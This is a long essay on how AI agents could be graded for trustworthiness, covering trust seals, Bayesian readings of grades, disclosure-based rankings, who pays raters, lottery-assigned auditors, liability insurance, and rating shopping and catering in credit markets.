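Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results*, found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, based on more than 500,000 popular sites, reports that 5.4 percent of sites with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without it. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. It gave each web form its own email address and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites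 offered and scanned for spyware.

Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out, so the seal probably attracted bad sites rather than making sites worse. Edelman (2009), an earlier version of the paper, reports that TRUSTe had revoked only two certifications in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to make a change in response. BBBOnLine, a competitor with somewhat stricter rules, did provide a mildly useful signal.

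TRUSTe (2006) disputed these conclusions, replying that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Even if both claims were true, the seal could still be uninformative. One certified site, Maxmoolah.com, offered "free" gifts, and a tester who gave it an email address received 485 different messages a week. The site's privacy policy allowed it to share users' addresses.

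Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and SiteAdvisor didn't test for exactly what TRUSTe required. A site could send hundreds of emails a week and still meet TRUSTe's rules. A customer who sees a "trust" seal is unlikely to know this, which is part of the problem. Edelman suggests that such seals survive because some users learn slowly or never, and because TRUSTe's earliest members were reputable.

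### How much an A should change a buyer's mind

The website study also implies that a mark is useful only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much a grade that meets this condition should raise the estimated probability that an agent is trustworthy.

Suppose 20 percent of agents are unsafe for a certain job. A rater gives an A to 90 percent of the safe agents and 40 percent of the unsafe ones. Then:

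chance that an A-rated agent is unsafe = (0.20 × 0.40) / (0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 10%

The result is easier to see with 1,000 agents:

| Grade | Safe agents | Unsafe agents | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 | 80 | 10% |
| Below A | 80 | 120 | 60% |
| All | 800 | 200 | 20% |

In this example, an A halves the chance that the agent is unsafe and a lower grade triples it, so a lower grade is a stronger reason to avoid an agent than an A is to trust one.

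Whether 10 percent is low enough depends on the job. Suppose an agent would save a company $15,000 a year, but an unsafe one would cost it $100,000. Without a grade, the expected loss is $20,000, so the company should not use the agent. With an A, the expected loss falls to $10,000 and the agent is worth using. If the agent could also access the company's bank account, and an unsafe one would cost $1 million, the expected loss would be $100,000 even with an A.

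The 10 percent is the chance of having picked an unsafe agent, not the share of tasks the agent will fail. An unsafe agent might fail often or rarely. The risk of having picked at least one unsafe agent grows when a company uses several. If it picks ten A-rated agents independently, that chance is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

An A is less reliable in a market where more agents are unsafe. If half of all agents were unsafe and the rater's accuracy stayed the same, 31 percent of the A-rated agents would be unsafe. An A may therefore mislead someone who trusts it as much in a marketplace full of unknown developers as among established office products. The calculation also assumes that each agent has only one chance at an A, which is false if its developer can try several raters.

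Readers also need to know how common a grade is. Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, distinguish between what a rating implies about a firm's absolute quality and what it implies about the firm's standing among others. In the example, 80 percent of agents have an A, so an A doesn't mean that an agent is unusually good. If the rater were as generous as San Diego and gave 999 of the 1,000 agents an A, choosing an agent with an A would reduce the chance of getting an unsafe one only from 20 percent to 19.9 percent, even if the one agent without an A was unsafe.

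A missing grade is harder to interpret than a low one. In Maricopa County, Arizona, restaurants could choose whether to post their grades online. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that they did so after only 58 percent of inspections. Restaurants with worse results generally posted less often, but among those with an A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. Similarly, an AI agent without a published grade may have failed the test, or its developer may have seen no need to take part.

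### Grades for documents instead of behavior

A trust score can also accurately measure the wrong thing. In August 2026, the technology news site Cybernews ranked 500 AI companies on trustworthiness. It scored each from 0 to 100 on security, data privacy, organizational transparency and public perception, and called those with 75 or more "AI Trustworthiness Leaders".

ContentGrip's *Cybernews ranks 500 AI firms on trust, exposing gaps in data disclosure* notes that the ranking scores public documentation, not what companies do. According to Brandsit's *Most AI companies do not explain how they use data*, Cybernews acknowledges that its method can't verify companies' practices. For the privacy scores, researchers read every company's privacy policy and judged how clearly it explained how data is collected, shared, used and retained.

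This can reward the wrong company. Suppose one company trains its models on customers' files and says so plainly, while another doesn't train on them but has a vague privacy policy. The first company would score higher on that point, although many customers would prefer the second. A company could also raise its score by rewriting its policy without changing its software.

The average scores in Compare the Cloud's *Security Scores Average 32/100 as Cybernews Ranks 500 AI Companies on Trustworthiness* reflect what information is easy to find. Organizational transparency averages 90, largely because basic facts about companies are public. Security averages 32, but a company with strong security could also score badly if it publishes little about it. Public reviews make up 35 percent of the total score, so a company with perfect reviews would need to average only about 62 on everything else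 to become a "Leader".

The research is still useful to a buyer who reads it as a study of disclosure, though the word "trustworthiness" invites the wrong conclusion. Electronic Specifier's *Which AI companies are most trustworthy?* reports that 63 percent of the companies didn't clearly disclose whether they train on customer data, with 42 percent saying nothing about it and 21 percent being vague. A buyer can take that finding to a supplier and ask for a commitment on training in the contract.

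Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index also scores disclosure, but its name makes that clear. Stanford (2025) reports that, among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to last and second-to-last, while AI21 Labs rose from second-to-last to first. These shifts reflect changes in what the companies publish. Meta, for instance, released no technical report for its flagship Llama 4 model. Someone who mistook the index for a safety ranking would conclude that Meta's models had become much more dangerous in two years, but the index doesn't measure how dangerous models are.

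### Choosing a format for each reader

A rater could keep the letter and add a range. Suppose a B allows up to 1 failure per 1,000 tasks, a C up to 5 and a D up to 20. One agent has no failures in 3,000 independent trials and another has none in 300. With the usual 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate, the first agent's range would be A to B and the second's A to D. A letter based only on the observed failure rate would be the same for both. The range shows that the second agent's result rests on much less evidence, but it doesn't show which kinds of failure the rater counted.

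A profile deals with that by giving a separate grade for each type of risk. It also helps when buyers want different things. Soon after the Los Angeles study, Leslie warned in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that one standard rating would work poorly for health insurance plans, because some people want the cheapest plan and others want good care at any price. Leslie added that insurers might change their behavior to suit the rating criteria, even if those weren't the best ones for patients. Users of AI agents have equally varied priorities. For example, a law firm may care most about leaked documents, and an online shop about mistaken payments.

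*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives a good reason to divide the profile by task. It argues that the trust placed in an agent should match its true capabilities, and that the oversight needed depends on the job. Deleting a database or executing a trade is hard to undo, so it calls for stricter controls than drafting an email. A profile could therefore grade reversible and irreversible actions separately.

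Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, offer another way to divide it. Their survey separates five kinds of trust:

- whether an agent's identity and claimed abilities are genuine
- whether it stays within the permissions it was given
- whether others can trace and check its information
- whether a group of agents can withstand bad participants
- whether someone can settle payments and assign responsibility afterwards

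This works better as a checklist for networks of agents than as a ready-made report card, because the last two items depend heavily on the system around the agent. But it shows how much a single "trust" grade would have to combine.

Profiles need more evidence than a single grade does, and more attention from readers. Five separate grades might need five times as many trials as one, unless the same trials could test several risks. Busy readers may also just count the As instead of checking each grade. The Boston Global Forum, a US think tank, plans to supplement its A–F ratings of AI with "red flag" indicators for unacceptable risks, which would at least make the worst result hard to miss.

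The remaining option is a pass or fail result for one stated use, such as "Pass: may buy household goods for up to $100 if the owner approves each purchase". This is easy to understand and hard to misapply to other uses. However, the rater has to decide on everyone's behalf how much risk is acceptable, and an agent that barely passes may be almost identical to one that barely fails.

| Format | Example | Main weakness | Most useful for |
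|---|---|---|---|
| Single letter | B | Hides the evidence and the type of failure | A quick first look at many agents |
| Letter with a range | B, possibly A to D | Hides the type of failure | Comparing agents built for the same job |
| Profile by type of risk | Payments B, privacy A, resistance to attack F | Needs more tests and more careful reading | Company buyers |
| Pass or fail for one use | Pass for approved purchases up to $100 | The rater chooses the acceptable risk | Consumers |
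| Full results as data | 2 failures in 6,000 payments, with dates and configuration | Too detailed for most people | Software, researchers and auditors |

For consumers, a pass for a stated use is probably the best choice, because few will study a profile before letting an agent order groceries. But there is no agreement on this yet. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a workshop on certifying agents that are loyal to their users. Some participants wanted three levels of certification, while others wanted a clearer yes-or-no standard. One of the next steps Consumer Reports listed was to research which marks work for consumers.

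Warnings may also help consumers. In *Digitizing Disclosure*, Dai and Luca (2018) worked with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco to test showing hygiene scores where people choose restaurants. This reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to the others. They then helped design an alert that appears only on certain restaurants' pages. A shop that offers AI agents could similarly show a prominent warning when an agent has failed a serious test, though the absence of a warning wouldn't prove that an agent is safe.

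A company buying an agent has more at stake and more time, so it should ask for a profile with a range for each grade. It can ignore risks that don't apply to its planned use and set a minimum grade for those that do. A hospital might reject any agent with a poor privacy grade, even if its other grades are high.

Software that reads scores doesn't need a letter, because it can process a table of results as easily as a B. It can't determine the failure rate from the letter alone. A rater should give it the event counted, the number of failures and trials, the range, the exact configuration and the date. Ho similarly recommends giving the public simple grades for restaurants and publishing the full inspection records in machine-readable form, so that others can build better summaries.

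## Deciding who pays the rater

A grade backed by thousands of trials is expensive to produce, so the rater has to charge somebody for it. Credit rating agencies charged investors until the early 1970s and have mostly charged issuers since. Economists have used that switch to measure how much the payer affects the grades.

### Why investors stopped paying

Ratings are hard to sell to readers because one subscriber can pass them on to everyone else. Investors could photocopy the agencies' manuals, and even those who never saw a rating could infer something from a bond's price. Bush (2022) blames this free-riding for much of the profit the industry lost when investors paid for ratings (*Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*). Charging issuers solved the problem because an issuer wants as many people as possible to read its rating.

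It also gave the agencies better information. According to Bush, ratings before 1970 did no better than other measures of credit risk, because all of them relied on the same public facts. An issuer that pays for a rating can show the agency its unpublished figures. By 2011, 99 percent of the outstanding ratings from registered US agencies were issuer-paid.

Both reasons apply to AI agents. A buyer can look up an agent's rating on a website without paying for it, and usually only the developer or the company running the agent has the logs that show how often it fails.

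The drawback is that an issuer can take its next bond to another agency. That threat was especially serious in mortgage securities, where a few banks brought in most of the business. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) cites SEC figures showing that 12 banks arranged 80 percent of a sample of subprime mortgage deals, and 11 arranged 92 percent of the collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) built from such deals. An agency typically earned its fee only if it issued the rating, so an agency that proposed an unwelcome rating could lose both the fee and the client.

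### When reputation keeps a rater honest

The agencies' main defence is that inflating grades would ruin their business, since issuers buy ratings only because investors trust them. Mandel adds that issuer-paid ratings are public, so anyone can criticize them, and that every downturn shows which ones were too generous.

Bolton and colleagues worked out when this threat is strong enough. In their model, a good investment never defaults and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. The agency's analysis identifies the right type with probability *e*. Issuers won't buy a bad rating, so if the analysis comes out bad, the agency can either report that and earn nothing or publish a good rating and collect the fee. Investors catch it only if the investment defaults. They then ignore its ratings, which costs it future profits worth *R*. The agency inflates the rating if:

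fee > *e* × *p* × *R*

Suppose the analysis is right 80 percent of the time, bad investments default 10 percent of the time and the agency's reputation is worth $10 million. The expected cost of inflating a rating is $800,000, so a $500,000 fee isn't enough to justify it. In a boom, bad investments might default only 5 percent of the time. The expected cost falls to $400,000, and the agency inflates the rating for the same fee.

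The problem gets worse when more investors take ratings at face value, because a good rating is then worth more to the issuer and the agency can charge more for it. Large issuers and repeat customers also tempt the agency more, because it has more income to lose by disappointing them.

The model assumes that after a default investors can tell whether the agency lied, which makes reputation a stronger check on the agency. Bolton and colleagues themselves call this assumption somewhat extreme. After 2008, for example, the agencies could reply that almost nobody had foreseen the crash.

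Raters of AI agents face most of these conditions now. Many buyers can't check a grade themselves, severe failures are rare, and a large developer could bring a rater a lot of business. Failures may also stay private, since a company has little reason to announce that its agent deleted records. If only one failure in five became public, the expected cost in the first example would fall from $800,000 to $160,000.

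Charging in advance would help. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, agreed with the three large agencies that issuers would pay for a rating regardless of the result. In the model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still shop around and the agency has less reason to invest in accurate analysis. A rater of agents could easily adopt the same rule. Outside the model, though, the developer would still choose who tests its next version, so a lenient rater could still expect more work.

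### What happened when the payer changed

Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and S&P in July 1974, so for about four years issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P began charging issuers, after which the difference disappeared.

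S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. That lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. A general improvement in bond quality can't explain the rise, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too. According to the published version (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012), S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where it or the issuer had more to gain.

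Defenders of issuer-pays explain the same change differently. They suggest that some companies may have deserved a higher rating all along and could now show the agency why. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to those that investors still paid for. The more optimistic issuer-paid ratings also predicted higher future profits.

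Both findings could be true. The increase was small, and better information may have justified part of it. But it is hard to see why bonds that brought in higher fees would also have had more hidden good news.

Another test came when Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began rating companies that S&P already rated. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings before and after. The study covers 588 companies and about 12,000 observations from 1999 to 2011, according to the CFA Institute's summary of the same title (2014). S&P's ratings became about three times as responsive to changes in credit risk, which Xia estimated with a standard default model. Share prices also fell more after S&P's downgrades, which suggests that the downgrades contained more information than before.

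Egan-Jones didn't choose companies at random, so something else about them may have changed at the same time. But S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones had given a lower rating than its own. That fits the explanation that S&P didn't want to look too generous next to a rater that issuers weren't paying.

*Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, which is paid by investors, with three issuer-paid agencies and found that neither way of paying produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and made fewer large downgrades, but it also reversed itself more often.

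Changing who pays the rater can't be expected to fix a poor method. Lucas makes the same point about S&P, which kept its subprime ratings too high even after it had almost no new subprime deals to win. Xia offers a more useful lesson for agents. A rater funded by buyers could check a sample of the agents that developers pay other raters to grade, and the risk of an embarrassing comparison might lead those raters to improve their grades.

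### Where agent raters get their money

No single payment model dominates among agent raters yet. Many raters also sell other products or services, which can bias a grade even if nobody pays for the grade itself.

The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) combines three such roles. *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with the company, describes technical standards for agents, regular audits against them, and insurance for when something still goes wrong.

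| Scheme | Who bears the cost of the grade | What else the rater or its partners sell |
|---|---|---|
| RiskRubric | The Cloud Security Alliance governs it and outside firms run the tests; basic grades are free to readers | The testing firms sell AI security products or consulting |
| AIRQ | Adversa AI | Attack testing and protection for agents |
| Experian Agent Trust | Businesses that receive agents' orders | Credit data and fraud checks |
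| HCS-25 | Whoever computes the score, such as a registry or marketplace | A marketplace may earn money from the agents it lists |
| AIUC | Companies that want their agents audited and insured | The audits and the insurance are themselves the product |

These side businesses push grades in different directions. Adversa AI gains when agents look dangerous, while a firm that sells to developers has a reason to grade their agents generously. The worst arrangement would be for a rater to give an agent a D, sell its developer the repairs and then raise the grade to a B. Credit rating agencies have a milder version of this problem because they sell advice, such as pre-rating assessments, to the issuers they rate.

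A rater could refuse to sell anything except ratings to the companies it grades. If that would put it out of business, it could at least publish how much it earned from each of them in the past year.

People who do this work acknowledge the problem. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation company, says it is "nearly impossible" for now to be a purely independent evaluator. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN expects people to doubt any "pay-for-play business" and wants an outside accreditor to check the evaluators. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, reports that many evaluators have commercial ties to companies they might have to evaluate, and that the field has no shared rules on such conflicts.

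Even research on auditing depends on funding from interested parties. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, lists Fathom and AIUC among the funders of AVERI, an institute that develops auditing standards but doesn't plan to audit anyone.

### Subscribers, public money and marketplaces

Charging the users of a grade would remove the developer's hold over the rater, but users have interests too. Mandel points out that an investor benefits from a low rating when buying a bond, because the bond then pays more interest, and from a slow downgrade after buying it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) offers preliminary evidence that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for. *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) found that Egan-Jones gave more favorable ratings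 to higher-yielding bonds, especially the kinds that insurers buy. A company that has built its customer service around one agent might also not want that agent downgraded.

Free-riding also limits what subscribers will pay. *The Economics of Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies* (Bongaerts, 2019) models a market in which investor-paid ratings are more accurate but can't take over, partly because other investors benefit from them without paying.

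This is less of a problem for some agent scores than for bonds. A token that vouches for one shopper's agent in one transaction is useless for any other, so shops can't share it. For an office agent, the rater could give away the letter grade and sell the detailed results. It could also buy the agent and test it without the developer's permission, whereas a bond analyst can't run a company's finances a thousand times to see how often it goes bankrupt. But the rater would still need someone's cooperation to see logs from real use.

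Public funding removes the need to please either side. The UK AI Security Institute already tests models with public funding. However, a government may be reluctant to fund critical ratings of an agent that its own departments use or that a favored national company makes. Mandel similarly worries that if the government decided which agencies could rate bonds, those agencies might hesitate to downgrade government debt.

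More government inspections also don't guarantee better behavior. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, retired officials raised the number of government inspections at randomly chosen factories from roughly two a year to four. Inspectors cited these factories for more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly, according to the preliminary analysis in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). The researchers attribute this to the several steps that still separated an inspection from a penalty.

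A marketplace that sells agents could pay for grades out of its commissions. It would want to keep out agents that lead to complaints, but it would also earn money from selling mediocre ones. Its interests would be closer to its customers' if it had to refund them when a graded agent failed.

### An auditor chosen by lottery

The best evidence on changing how auditors are chosen and paid comes from the same project in Gujarat. Certain polluting factories had to have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, as bond issuers do with rating agencies.

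The audit rules included safeguards. The state recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its license. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

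Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system at 473 factories over two years. They left about half under the old rules. For the others, they made four changes:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
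- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. The new system made such false reports about 80 percent less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come just from hiring better auditors.

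Pollution from the factories also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report. The state began requiring random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

Because the researchers made these changes together, nobody knows how much the lottery alone contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Even with a lottery, an auditor could take the fee and invent the readings if nobody re-checked them, and re-checks alone would not stop a reputation for leniency from attracting clients.

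The re-checks and bonuses in Gujarat also partly answer Mandel's objection that agencies chosen at random would have no reason to do good work, because they gave auditors a reason. This would be harder to do for bonds, since nobody can quickly measure whether a ten-year rating is right. A test of an AI agent is more like a smokestack reading, because a second laboratory can repeat it on the same configuration a week later.

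In a version for agents, developers might pay into a common fund, and an administrator would draw a rater from a list of those qualified for that type of agent. The fee would cover the full cost of testing. A second rater would repeat one test in five with fresh tasks, and neither the first rater nor the developer would know in advance which tests would be repeated. Raters whose results the repeat tests confirm would earn more.

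If each trial costs $4 to run and check, the 3,000 trials behind the sample grade B cost at least $12,000. A rater that charges only $5,000 for the grade probably hasn't run them all.

The lottery still needs someone to decide which raters qualify, and that person will face lobbying. Re-checks can show that a rater reported its tests honestly, but not that those tests predict rare failures in use. Developers also have to take part. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about 30 percent of the factories didn't submit one in a given year under either system. The developers with the most to hide would probably skip a voluntary lottery unless large customers refused to buy agents that hadn't gone through it.

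### Licensed verifiers or insurers

Lawmakers now face the same choice for advanced AI. Several US proposals rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check AI developers or systems against safety standards. In most versions, the developer would choose and pay its IVO.

Weil (2026), a law professor and fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that this repeats the central mistake of credit ratings. If IVOs compete for developers' business, a developer can look for the most lenient one. Supporters expect the government to revoke the licenses of IVOs that grade too easily, but a government able to second-guess IVOs' technical judgments would have much less need for them.

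Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates the risk has to pay the resulting claims, and one that overestimates it loses the customer to a competitor. Insurers could hire the same specialists an IVO would, or pay an independent rater, which would then answer to a company with money at stake. The government would only have to set the minimum coverage and make sure insurers could pay claims.

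Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products, is the usual example of a certifier that works although manufacturers pay it. Weil notes that fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they lost money when bad wiring burned buildings down. Having manufacturers pay still works today because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want a reliable mark. Much of the danger from advanced AI, however, falls on outsiders, such as a company that someone else's agent hacks.

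That distinction is useful for grading ordinary agents too. If an office agent deletes files, its owner suffers and has a reason to demand honest grades, but the owner also has to be able to tell which agent caused the damage. The TRUSTe seal failed even though certified websites harmed their own visitors, probably because few visitors could trace their junk mail back to a particular site.

Some supporters of IVOs want limits on whom developers can hire. In June 2026, a month before Weil's essay, Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticized an OpenAI proposal under which developers would hire their own auditors. Fathom prefers licensed evaluators with rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. It also cites an Anthropic proposal for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators.

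A commentary in Fortune (2026) defends licensed verifiers by comparison with other industries, noting that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. But those companies generally choose and pay their auditors, so the comparison doesn't answer Weil's objection.

The Gujarat experiment supports part of each argument. As Weil would expect, licensing alone didn't keep auditors honest. But the state improved auditing without insurers or a large staff of experts, by changing how auditors were chosen and paid and having a second set of engineers repeat some of the measurements. Pooled funding for IVOs would be a step in that direction, provided developers also lose the right to pick their verifier.

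### Pricing a loss that has rarely happened

Insurers have little data on losses from AI, but Weil replies that they have never waited for complete records. They covered satellite launches before any satellites had been lost, and from 1957 they formed pools to cover nuclear reactors that had never melted down. They can charge more where evidence is limited, which would reward developers for making their systems easier to evaluate.

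The nuclear example is weaker because the 1957 law also capped the industry's liability and backed the private pools with government money. For now, many insurers are excluding AI from their policies instead of pricing the risk. Mosaic, an insurer cited by Tech Policy Press, explained that the industry sees the technology as too much of a "black box".

CSIS considers the lack of information the most basic problem, because insurers can't verify whether a customer has the safeguards it claims. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and, according to CSIS, never developed a way to verify customers' safeguards. Mandatory insurance would create demand for such checks, but someone would still have to develop them.

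An example shows when losses would lead an insurer to correct its mistakes. Suppose it sells $10 million of cover to each of 100 companies that use agents. Each company's true chance of a full claim is 1 percent a year, but the insurer believes it is 0.2 percent, so it charges each company $20,000. It collects $2 million in total when it should expect $10 million in claims.

If the claims are independent, the insurer has a 37 percent chance of getting through the first year without a claim and a 13 percent chance of getting through two, so it will probably learn about failures early. But if all 100 companies use the same model and would fail together, the insurer has a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim. Until the failure comes, it would look competent, as the raters of mortgage CDOs did in 2005. Then it would owe $1 billion.

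Having money at stake didn't prevent such mistakes in 2008. UBS lost tens of billions of dollars on subprime securities, and AIG, which had insured large amounts of mortgage CDOs, needed a government rescue. Weil agrees that bearing risk isn't enough and that insurers also need enough capital to cover what they insure. Weil and Arnold (2025) add in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* that insurance probably won't work unless the law makes companies liable for the harm.

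Insurance therefore suits frequent, countable losses, such as mistaken purchases. If an insurer covered a million purchases a month and expected 200 errors but received 1,000 claims, it would know within weeks that its estimate was wrong. It could then hire raters and judge them by how well their grades predicted claims.

Weil acknowledges that an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor in an extreme catastrophe, because the damage would exceed what the insurer could pay. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the remaining risk. Random assignment and repeated tests would be useful here too, since they can expose a careless assessment before anyone suffers a loss.

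## Stopping developers from shopping for grades and faking reviews

No matter who pays the raters, a developer can ask several for a grade and publish only the best. This practice, called rating shopping, inflates grades even when every rater is honest. Scores based on user feedback are even easier to inflate, because a developer can write the reviews itself.

### How honest raters produce inflated grades

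Suppose three raters score the same agent, and their errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, centered on zero. The average of the three scores is unbiased, but the highest is too high by 3 / (2√π), or about 0.85, standard deviations on average. With two raters the figure is 0.56, and with ten it is 1.54.

*Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) explains why shopping for ratings matters most for complicated products. Raters of a simple bond mostly agree, so an issuer gains little by asking a second one. If their errors have a standard deviation of 2 points on a 100-point scale, the highest of three scores is on average only 1.7 points too high. If the product is hard to analyze and the standard deviation is 10 points, the highest score is on average 8.5 points too high, which could easily raise the product's letter grade.

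Two honest raters can score the same AI agent differently, because they may choose different tasks, attacks and definitions of failure, and because the agent's results can change from one run to the next.

Shopping also weakens what a letter tells a buyer. In the example of 1,000 agents, 200 of them unsafe, an A from a single rater leaves a 10 percent chance that the agent is unsafe. Now suppose every developer may try three independent raters and publish any A it gets. A safe agent fails to get one only if all three raters turn it down, which happens once in 1,000 cases. An unsafe agent gets at least one A with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4 percent. Then:

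chance that an A-graded agent is unsafe = (0.20 × 0.784) / (0.20 × 0.784 + 0.80 × 0.999) ≈ 16%

Without a rating, the chance is 20 percent, so shopping has removed almost two thirds of the A's value. If developers could try ten raters, the chance would be 19.9 percent.

The difference is large enough to change a decision. For the company that would save $15,000 a year with an agent but lose $100,000 to an unsafe one, the expected loss rises from $10,000 to $16,400, so it should now refuse. The A on the label looks the same in both cases. (If the raters tend to make the same mistakes, a developer gains less from trying another one, and the damage is smaller.)

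### When raters loosen their own standards

Rating shopping doesn't change raters' standards, but in rating catering, a rater loosens its standards to match a more lenient rival or to please a client, usually because it fears losing the fee. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) looked for both in the market for CDOs.

Across 2,790 CDOs, tranches with a AAA from both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those with a AAA from only one of them. If bankers had simply shopped among agencies that kept to their standards, the tranches with two ratings should have been safer. Investors apparently believed they were, since they accepted lower yields on them. Bankers also hid fewer bad ratings than one might expect, since both agencies had rated 84.7 percent, by value, of the AAA tranches that either had rated.

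That comparison alone doesn't prove catering, because bankers may have sought a second rating for the deals that were hardest to sell. Griffin and colleagues therefore collected the assumptions both agencies had used for 716 CDOs. For the same deal, the agencies' estimates of default probability differed by 30.3 percent on average, and their estimates of default correlation by 57.2 percent. Put into a single model, these differences would have changed the size of the AAA tranche by 10.5 percent. Yet the agencies usually approved AAA tranches of the same size.

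They got there by adjusting their results toward each other. When Moody's model supported 10 percent more AAA than S&P's, S&P typically added 7 percent to its own model's figure. When S&P's assumptions were more generous by the same amount, Moody's added 3.5 percent.

The agencies didn't discuss their results with each other, but a banker could tell one of them what the other was thinking. Before the post-crisis reforms, a banker who disliked a rating could also pay a small fee to end the contract and keep the result secret. Eric Kolchinsky, who had run the Moody's team for these CDOs, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had refused one particularly questionable deal. The banker brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

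The adjustments predicted later downgrades at both agencies, as Griffin and Tang had already found at one, so the adjustments probably didn't reflect hidden strengths in the deals. When S&P had originally considered a CDO's assets riskier than Moody's did, it later downgraded that CDO further than Moody's did. The agencies' first opinions were more informative than the ratings they published.

Some shopping probably happened too. Benmelech and Dlugosz's *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009) found that structured finance tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded, which is what shopping would produce. But more than 80 percent of the tranches had two or three ratings, and the data end in January 2008, before many of the worst downgrades. Catering looks like the larger problem for CDOs.

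### Whether more raters make ratings better

More competition among rating agencies might improve ratings, but if issuers pick the rater, agencies may also compete by being lenient. Regulators and investors have often called for more competition. Paul Schott Stevens, who led the US mutual fund industry's trade association, told a Senate committee that it was the best way to keep ratings reliable. A newcomer might use better methods, and readers can compare its grades with the old ones. In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, however, more raters give issuers more chances to shop for a high grade.

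In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used those differences to test how competition from Fitch affected ratings from Moody's and S&P. Where Fitch's share grew more, ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became less closely related to the yields investors demanded.

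S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies with speculative grades were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with investment grades when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

But Fitch didn't choose its industries at random, and something else about them could have affected both its growth and the ratings. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the evidence for this reason. Becker and Milbourn had found that Fitch's share was unrelated to an industry's profits or its demand for debt. They had also found that companies' accounts predicted default as well as before, so default had not become harder to foresee. Shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rated practically every bond that Fitch did. Becker and Milbourn suggest instead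 that competition reduced the profits the older agencies could expect from a good reputation, which gave them less reason to protect it.

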